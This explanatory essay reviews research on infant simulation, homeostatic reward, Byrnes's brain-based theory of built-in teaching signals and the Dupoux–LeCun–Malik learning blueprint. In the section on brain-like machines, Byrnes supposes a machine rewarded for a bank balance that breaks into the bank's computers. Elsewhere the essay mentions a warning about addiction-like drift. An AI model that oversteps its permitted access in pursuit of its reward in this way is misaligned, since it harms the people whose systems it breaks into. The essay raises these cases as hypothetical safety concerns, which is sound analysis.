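Researchers can restore the link between movement and sensation by putting a learner in a simulated body. Mattern, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) built *MIMo*, a virtual 18-month-old with two eyes, a sense of balance, a sense of where its limbs are, and touch sensors all over its skin. A learning program can control its joints or muscles, so what the program senses depends on how it moves the body.

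*MIMo grows! Simulating body and sensory development in a multimodal infant model* (López, Lenz and colleagues, 2025) extended the model to cover ages from birth to 24 months. Its body now grows heavier and stronger, its sight sharpens with age, and its nerve signals take time to travel. The researchers trained it to reach by rewarding it for touching a target. When they delayed its sensory signals by 200 milliseconds, roughly an adult's fastest reaction time, it took longer to learn and its movements became erratic. So a more lifelike body can make learning harder unless the learner also has whatever the brain uses to compensate. MIMo still lacks smell, hearing and pain, and the researchers call building a true digital twin of an infant too daunting a task.

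A program that controls MIMo does not move like a baby, though. López, Kanazawa and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Infant First-Person Sensorimotor Experience via Motion Retargeting from Babies to Humanoids*, transferred a real baby's movements to simulated bodies, in these steps:

1. Several cameras film a six-month-old lying on its back for just under two minutes.
2. Software finds the joints and a few points on the face in each picture, and combines the views to locate them in three dimensions.
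3. The researchers scale MIMo's body to match the baby's.
4. In each frame, virtual markers pull MIMo's joints towards the positions of the baby's joints, like the strings of a puppet.
5. The simulator records what MIMo's eyes, skin, joints and sense of balance register in that position.

MIMo's joints were on average 4.6 millimetres from the baby's, in a body 66 centimetres long. MIMo therefore follows the baby closely, but its simulated sensations could still be wrong.

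The researchers could partly check the simulated touch. People watched the video and noted each time one of the baby's hands touched its head, torso, arms or legs, and the researchers compared these counts with the simulated contacts. A simulated version of iCub, a robot the size of a four-year-old, matched the counts best, although it had followed the baby's position much less accurately than MIMo had. Even with iCub, 13 per cent of the left hand's touches were on the left leg, compared with 9 per cent in the video. Accurate positions evidently do not guarantee accurate touch, because a few millimetres can decide whether a hand touches a leg or passes just above it.

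Other sensations are harder to check because nobody can measure the pressure the baby felt or the tension in its muscles. In the demonstration of a baby looking at its own hand, the researchers themselves turned iCub's eyes towards the hand. Because the markers move the body, the reconstruction contains what the baby might have felt but not its brain's commands to move.

Much of what a young baby feels comes from being held, so *Infant simulator with an embodied caregiver* (Vaculinova and Hoffmann, 2026) adds a simulated caregiver to MIMo. The researchers recorded the movements of an actor holding and stroking a newborn-sized doll, then replayed them with the simulated caregiver and infant. The program records whether each touch on the infant's skin comes from the caregiver, the infant's own body or something else.

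To check the contacts, the researchers covered the actor's upper body in wet paint, had her hold the doll in three still poses, and compared the paint marks with the simulated touches. The simulation reproduced most of the touched areas but missed many on the head. MIMo's head is a plain sphere, and the markers on the doll's head kept it from settling into the actor's arm. This is a serious gap for a model of feeding, because a touch on the cheek triggers rooting. The simulated infant was also completely passive, so it touched itself mainly where the caregiver's arms pressed its limbs together.

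Neither study trained a model on the reconstructed sensations. The sensations could be used to test whether a learner benefits from feeling its own movements, but nobody has yet done this.

### Reward as a return to balance

A hungry baby at the breast gets something from its mother's presence that no camera records: its hunger goes away. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turned this relief into a formula for reward. Homeostasis is the body's regulation of quantities such as temperature and blood sugar, each of which has an ideal value called a set point. The further the body is from its set points, the stronger the drive to act:

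D(H) = (Σᵢ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

Here H is the state of the body, hᵢ is the current level of one quantity, hᵢ* is its set point, and the sum runs over all the quantities. The numbers n and m determine how steeply the drive rises. The reward for an event is the amount by which it lowers the drive:

r = D(before) − D(after)

Suppose a baby's energy is 4 units below its set point and each feed supplies 2 units. If energy is the only need, with n = 4 and m = 2, the drive is the square of the shortfall.

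| Feed | Shortfall before | Drive before | Shortfall after | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 16 | 2 | 4 | 12 |
| Second | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The same amount of milk gives three times as much reward when the baby is hungrier. A third feed would take the baby 2 units past the set point and give a reward of −4. If the baby were also 3 units too cold, the first feed would lower the drive only from 18.36 to 9.85, a reward of 8.51 instead of 12, because one strong need reduces the reward for relieving another.

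The two feeds give a total reward of 16, however long the baby waits for them. A learner that only added up its rewards would therefore have no reason to hurry. Reinforcement learning usually discounts later rewards, for example by multiplying them by 0.9 for each step of delay. Feeding at once then gives 12 + 0.9 × 4 = 15.6, and waiting one step lowers this to 14.0. Keramati and Gutkin proved that, with discounting, the behaviour that maximises reward also keeps the body closest to its set points over time.

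The theory also explains how animals learn to act before a need arises. In an earlier experiment, researchers gave animals a distinctive cue and then an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, every day for eight days. The drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the cue came without alcohol and the animals' temperature rose above normal, so they had learned to warm up in advance. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated animals learned to do the same. Porr and Wörgötter's robots also learned to act early, but their reflex determined which way to turn, whereas a learner with a homeostatic reward has to find the right action by trial and error.

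### Agents with bodily needs

Researchers have since built this reward into larger simulated agents. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* applies it to deep networks that learn to feed over long periods. The review *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an agent whose parts each learn to satisfy one need and compete to choose the next action. *Interoceptive Attention as Dynamic Homeostatic Prioritization in a Foraging Agent* (2026) also addresses how to choose between needs.

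In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), agents in small simulated worlds earned reward by keeping their own bodies near a set point. Some could also observe a partner's internal state, but this alone did not lead them to help. They helped only when the researchers linked the two bodies so that the partner's distress disturbed the agent's own balance.

*Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) proposes a wider role for estimates of an internal state, which would serve as a reward and also adjust how the system learns. This is closer to what noradrenaline does in rat pups.

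Children born unable to feel pain often bite their tongues or burn themselves because nothing teaches them to stop. A robot that can break may also need a signal like pain, and engineers can already give it a bump sensor or a penalty for damage. But the agents with simulated hunger learned what to do, not how to recognise things. None of them had to use the arrival of food to learn what a face looks like. The idea that hunger or comfort would help a machine learn to see therefore still rests on an analogy with animals.

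## Proposals to build teaching signals into machines

The machines described so far each had one or two built-in signals, such as a bump sensor, a mover detector or simulated hunger, which researchers chose for a particular task. Two proposals would give a machine many such signals and use them to guide most of its learning. One, by Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, is based on a theory of the brain. The other is by the cognitive scientist Emmanuel Dupoux and the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik. Nobody has yet built a complete machine from either proposal.

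### A teacher inside the brain

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, starts with random connections and gets its knowledge from experience. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) reports Byrnes's rough estimate that it makes up 96 per cent of the brain. The steering subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and the brainstem. Genes specify its circuits, which change little during life.

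The steering subsystem has simple senses of its own. Before the cortex has learned what a spider is, for example, the superior colliculus can respond to something that scuttles. Such detectors are crude, so one for spiders would also respond to a centipede and would miss a spider that kept still. When a detector responds, the steering subsystem triggers a reflex and sends teaching signals, including rewards, to the learning subsystem.

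The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone argues in an essay for the magazine Asterisk that AI researchers have neglected this kind of teaching. He lists three ingredients of a learning system: its architecture, the rule by which it learns from errors, and the training signals that define those errors. In his view, researchers have largely mastered architectures and learning rules but have explored few of the possible training signals.

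He argues that evolution built in many intermediate rewards, for food, warmth, play, exploration and company, because rewards for survival and reproduction alone would come too late to teach a young animal anything. Squirrels and humans have broadly similar learning subsystems, but squirrels learn to bury nuts and humans learn to deceive one another because their steering subsystems reward different things.

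### How an old reaction attaches to a new concept

People become nervous when they see a spider, and also when someone says there is one behind them. The spider detector cannot cause the second reaction, because no spider is in view and the detector cannot interpret speech. The learning subsystem can interpret speech, but genes cannot wire its concept of a spider to the fear reaction, because nobody can know before birth which nerve cells will represent spiders.

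Byrnes's solution is a learned predictor he calls a Thought Assessor. It receives signals from many parts of the learning subsystem and learns to predict one signal from the steering subsystem, such as the alarm that makes the heart race. The real alarm serves as the label. Byrnes thinks the brain has hundreds or thousands of these predictors, for reactions ranging from goosebumps to crying.

For example, the predictor could give each concept a weight, starting at zero, and predict the alarm by adding up the weights of the active concepts. After each event, it would change each of those weights by 0.2 times the difference between the actual and predicted alarm.

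| Event | Predicted alarm | Actual alarm | New weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider on an exercise bike | 0 | 1 | Spider 0.20, bike 0.20 |
| Spider in the garden | 0.20 | 1 | Spider 0.36, garden 0.16 |
| Spider in the bath | 0.36 | 1 | Spider 0.49, bath 0.13 |
| Exercise bike, no spider | 0.20 | 0 | Bike 0.16 |

The concept of a spider gains weight at each encounter because it is the only one present every time. When someone later says "there's a spider behind you", the words activate the concept and the predictor produces an alarm of 0.49, about half as strong as for a real spider, so an idea now triggers a built-in reaction to a scuttling shape. Porr and Wörgötter's robots learned to predict a bump from their range finder in much the same way, but their designers had chosen that sensor, whereas Byrnes's predictor can use any concept the learner has acquired.

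The exercise bike example comes from a reader of *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, who objected that if the predictor learns from everything in mind at the time, people should come to fear exercise bikes. Byrnes replies that they do, very slightly. He expects a stronger reaction to the same bike in the same basement than to another bike elsewhere, and a noticeable fear of bikes in general only after spiders have appeared on several. Researchers could test this by measuring sweating or heart rate, but it would be a weak test of the theory because most accounts of conditioning predict the same reactions.

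The example also shows that the theory still needs a precise rule for when the absence of a spider counts as evidence of safety. If every false warning counted as an event with no alarm, ten of them would reduce the spider's weight from 0.49 to about 0.05. Byrnes avoids this by having the steering subsystem treat the prediction as correct when its own detectors provide no further information. But the subsystem must reject the prediction in other cases, or people would never get over a fear of exercise bikes. Byrnes says only that such fears presumably fade.

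### Evidence for the two subsystems

Marblestone cites a 2023 mouse-brain study by Fei Chen and colleagues, which found that a disproportionate number of the brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. This would be expected if evolution had put its detailed instructions there and left the cortex as a fairly uniform learner. But these regions also control breathing, temperature and sleep, which could require many cell types even if the regions sent the cortex no teaching signals.

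His evidence from birdsong is more specific. A young songbird memorises an older bird's song and then practises it thousands of times. Some of its dopamine cells, which carry reward signals, respond to how closely each note matches the memorised version. When the bird sings to a mate instead of practising, the same circuits suppress the error signals. So a brain can reward itself for matching something it has learned, and can turn that teaching signal off. In fruit flies, about 20 kinds of dopamine cell send signals to different compartments of the brain's centre for learning associations, which suggests many specialised teaching signals instead of one general reward.

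These findings show that brains have varied internal teachers, but not that the rest of the brain starts from scratch, which is a separate and riskier part of the theory. That part is hard to reconcile with Wood's newborn chicks, which kept expecting a hidden object to be where it had disappeared, even after thousands of contrary examples. If that expectation belongs to the learning subsystem, the examples should have changed it. If it belongs to the steering subsystem, that subsystem must contain more than the crude detectors Byrnes describes.

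A direct test would block the alarm's route to the predictors while a young animal meets something it fears by instinct. The animal should still flee but not be afraid of the place the next day. If it was afraid of the place, and no other route had carried the signal, this part of the theory would be wrong. Researchers could also look for cells in a newborn's cortex that respond to a category such as faces before the animal has seen any, and check whether the response remains when they silence the superior colliculus. If the response remained, the cortex would have started with more than random connections.

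### What a brain-like machine would want

Byrnes developed the theory because he worries about future AI. In *New version of intro to brain like AGI safety*, he traces all human desires, including those for compassion and justice, directly or indirectly to built-in rewards. A machine with the same design would get its knowledge and skill from its learning subsystem, but its goals would depend on the rewards its makers had built in.

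Byrnes thinks some drives, such as curiosity, are probably necessary for a machine to become intelligent, so developers will include them. In his view kindness is not necessary, since some people with little sympathy for others are highly capable. A company might leave it out and reward its machine for increasing a bank balance, which could work well until the machine became able to break into the bank's computers. Byrnes therefore wants researchers to find out how human social instincts work, so that they can build an edited version into machines.

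Byrnes's own sketch of compassion uses the same kind of predictor. While a child is paying attention to its own body, the predictor learns which of the child's concepts go with real pain. Later the child sees someone else fall. A built-in detector for other people briefly shifts the child's attention away from its own body, and the thought of the other person's pain activates the same concepts. The predictor then produces a weak pain signal, which the steering subsystem can treat as being about someone else because the detector for people has just responded. Byrnes says he is much more confident about the crude detectors and the predictors than about particular social instincts like this one.

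Marblestone adds that if large language models become generally intelligent by their present route, Byrnes's theory would be of little help in making AI safe. These models absorb a great deal about human values from text, and developers then train them further with rewards the developers choose. Even a complete understanding of how the human brain steers itself might not apply to a machine far more intelligent than a person.

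### Observation, action and a controller

*Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) focuses more on how machines learn than on what they would want. A child chooses what to attend to, and moves between watching, trying things out and asking for help. Engineers plan the stages of an AI model's learning and prepare its data, and the model largely stops learning when people start to use it. The paper proposes a three-part machine that would do this planning for itself.

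System A learns from observation through self-supervised learning. It handles large amounts of data well, but it has no way to select what to observe next and has difficulty distinguishing causes from coincidences.

System B learns from action, mainly through reinforcement learning. It can discover solutions it hasn't been shown, but it needs a great many attempts, especially when it controls a body with hundreds of possible movements.

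Each system can make up for some of the other's weaknesses. System A can turn millions of pixels into a short description of a scene, which leaves System B with fewer possibilities to try. It can also predict the results of an action before System B takes it, and its prediction errors can serve as a reward for exploring. System B can collect better data for System A by turning the head or picking up a toy.

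The controller, System M, decides which of them learns, from what, and when. It does not process pictures or sounds itself. It receives a few summary signals and opens or closes the connections between the senses, the two learning systems and a memory store. The signals are of three kinds:

| Kind of signal | Examples | A possible response |
|---|---|---|
| State of the learner's own knowledge | Uncertainty, novelty, prediction error | Explore the new toy |
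| Built-in detectors | A face, a direct gaze, a looming object | Attend to the face and learn from it |
| State of the body | Energy, pain, arousal | Stop exploring and find food |

Sleep is the clearest example of such switching. The brain largely blocks sensory input and movement, then replays memories so that learning continues offline.

System M switches between Systems A and B by fixed rules, although A and B themselves change throughout life. Dupoux and colleagues admit that a fixed controller may seem extreme, since people learn how to learn at school. They reply that it could still respond to pointing, eye contact or a commanding tone, and direct the learning systems to whatever the teacher is showing. But they also want it to consider how much the learner trusts the teacher. Trust in a particular person is learned, so the controller would need a way to read it, and Byrnes's predictors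 might provide one.

### The problem of starting all three

None of the three systems works well until the others do, which Dupoux and colleagues call a chicken-and-egg problem. System A needs the data that System B's actions provide, and System B needs System A to interpret its sensory input. System M needs reliable estimates of uncertainty from both, which neither can give until it has learned something.

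Animals get around it by inheriting a nervous system that already partly works. The proposal is to imitate evolution with a search on two timescales:

1. A set of numbers, φ, plays the part of the genes. It specifies the first versions of Systems A and B, and the whole of System M.
2. The machine lives a simulated life. At each step, System M determines how A and B learn from the environment.
3. At the end of the life, a formula written by the researchers scores how well the machine did over the whole of it.
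4. The search changes φ to improve the score, and a new life begins.

The researchers would design only the scoring formula and the simulated worlds. The search would have to find everything else, including which detectors to build in. Dupoux and colleagues suggest starting with simple, predictable worlds and gradually making them more varied, so that the three systems can develop together. They point out that many signals that guide animals are easy to compute. For example, a newborn's preference for faces may be little more than a preference for a dark T shape on a light background.

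The main obstacle is the amount of computation required, because a whole life provides only one score. Dupoux and colleagues expect the search to need millions of lives, each with millions of pieces of data. A million lives of a million steps each is 10¹² steps, which would take one processor about 32 years at a thousandth of a second per step. A large model needs far more time per step. Running many lives at once would shorten the wait but not reduce the total computation. In a footnote to *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, Byrnes notes that even ambitious searches over learning methods have covered a space of only about 100 bits. That is about as much information as a dozen characters of text, while a program for a learning method runs to many pages.

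The search would also make the machine's motives harder to foresee. Dupoux and colleagues warn that a machine guided by internal signals could develop something like addiction if those signals no longer matched its surroundings, as can happen in animals. The rat pups that learned to like a smell paired with shock had a similar problem. The researchers also ask whether a machine with pain-like signals would deserve moral consideration.

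Dupoux and colleagues call their architecture a "tentative blueprint" and report no experiments with it. They think machines that learn autonomously across a broad range of tasks are probably decades away. Parts of the architecture exist separately, such as programs that choose their own training examples or switch between quick responses and planning, but nobody has combined them under one controller.

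Dupoux and colleagues suggest comparing machines with people on how many attempts they need to learn a new video game, or how many hours of speech they need to learn a language. To find out whether the controller, System M, is responsible for any improvement, researchers would also have to test the same two learning systems with a schedule written by engineers instead of the controller. If the blueprint is right, the machine with the controller should learn faster, especially when its surroundings change in ways the engineers did not foresee. If the schedule did as well, the machine would not need System M. Removing the built-in detectors but keeping the uncertainty signals would show whether a machine benefits from something like an infant's preference for faces.

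### The bitter lesson

The history of AI gives reasons to doubt both proposals. In 2019 Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, described what he called the bitter lesson. As Marblestone summarises it, simple general methods with enormous amounts of computing and data have done better than carefully designed details, whether or not those details came from the brain. Researchers have repeatedly built their knowledge of a problem into a system, and a more general method has later outperformed it.

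Progress since 2019 has strengthened the argument. The leading models of 2026 solve research problems in mathematics and complete software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have no reflexes, hunger or preference for faces, so a machine can evidently reach a very high level in some fields without these, whatever infants gain from them.

Some advocates of a new approach still reject language models altogether. In *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, Dina (2026) reports that LeCun considers them a dead end and left Meta to build models of the physical world at his own company, AMI. That view is hard to reconcile with how far language models have come, and LeCun now has a commercial interest in the alternative. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander more usefully asks how much of a new paradigm anyone would need. He expects future systems to keep neural networks,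 and probably deep learning too, so built-in teaching signals might add to present models instead of replacing them.

The bitter lesson also counts against the two proposals to different degrees. Dupoux and colleagues want to find the controller by search, a general method that depends on computing power. Byrnes wants people to work out particular human instincts and build them in, which is closer to what Sutton warned about. But someone has to choose the rewards for every system that learns from them, however general its learning method. In mathematics and programming, developers can base the reward on a program that checks the answer. Success in those fields supports Marblestone's view that training signals matter, but it also shows that a good signal need not come from biology.

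In the Sequoia Capital interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton says that language models amount to only about a quarter of intelligence and that all learning should be continual. He and Javed, his former student, have founded a company to build machines that learn from their own experience. They call training on synthetic data "a big mistake", because the world is far more complex than any simulator. If they are right, a controller that evolved in simulated worlds might work badly in the real one.

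### Data, curation and learning after release

Defenders of built-in teaching signals can accept all this and still make the narrower claims about data, human preparation and learning after release.

Oppenheimer (2026), in *Baby Geniuses*, reports that language models train on roughly 10,000 to 100,000 times as much language as a child ever hears. The models also learn law, chemistry and dozens of languages, so the ratio exaggerates how much they would need to match a child. The ratio also doesn't show that reflexes explain the difference. Aw and colleagues' model learned to follow and outline objects from one child's video without any reflex, though researchers wrote the fixed procedures for extracting its answers.

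There is better evidence that a learner's own actions improve its data. Oppenheimer describes work by the psychologist Chen Yu, who used head cameras to record toddlers and their parents playing together. Networks trained to recognise objects learned more from the toddlers' view than from the parents'. In another of Yu's studies, toddlers looking at a picture book learned words more efficiently when they pointed at the pictures themselves than when they followed a parent's pointing. This fits the idea that System B can help System A. But children may point at pictures whose names they already half know, which would also make the words easier to learn.

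Dupoux and colleagues remark that engineers and researchers do the work of System M in today's AI systems. But other AI models are taking over some of this work. Gemini, for example, selected the useful utterances for Frank and colleagues' word learner. The learner improved, which shows that choosing what to learn from matters, as both proposals predict. Gemini's ability to choose came from training on human text and pictures, so an inborn detector is not the only way to make that choice.

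Learning after release is the most disputed of the three. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of it a huge problem, and that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thought it might be easier than it looks, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

Whether Douglas was right depends on what counts as learning. A model can write notes for itself and read them later without any change to its weights. *Prosaic Continual Learning* expects this to become quite useful over 2026 and 2027, as models get better at using long texts and at ignoring notes that don't apply. In one example, Claude ignored an irrelevant note about an apple, but another model, Kimi K2.5, kept bringing it up.

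Byrnes argues that note-taking is no substitute for learning, since a 15-year-old with a perfect notebook is still not an expert with 20 years' experience. He proposes a thought experiment that could prove him wrong. Researchers would train a language model on text with all linear algebra, and everything that depends on it, removed. They would then give the model several textbooks on the subject, without changing its weights, and ask it questions that go beyond them. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail, because each idea in the books depends on others it has never learned, and it would have to make sense of these ideas again for every word it writes.

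Readers of his essay disagreed. One argued that the model could write itself explanations that made the next step easier, and could be trained to do this well. Another pointed to a method that the company Sakana published in February 2026, in which one network reads a document and immediately produces changes to another network's weights. Byrnes does not count this as open-ended learning, by which he means new knowledge building on earlier new knowledge for years.

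He also cited mathematicians' view that language models had not produced useful new concepts. Models have since solved major open problems, which weakens this argument, although a proof can be new without introducing a new concept. His experiment would be a better test, but removing linear algebra would also remove much of physics and statistics, so researchers might start with a smaller, more isolated subject and a smaller model.

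If the model succeeded, Byrnes would be wrong about what it can learn from text alone. If it failed, that would show only that the model needs to change its weights to learn a new subject. To show that it also needs built-in drives, researchers would have to keep training two copies on the same amount of unsorted experience, giving only one of them signals such as curiosity or a preference for human speech, and compare what the copies learned.
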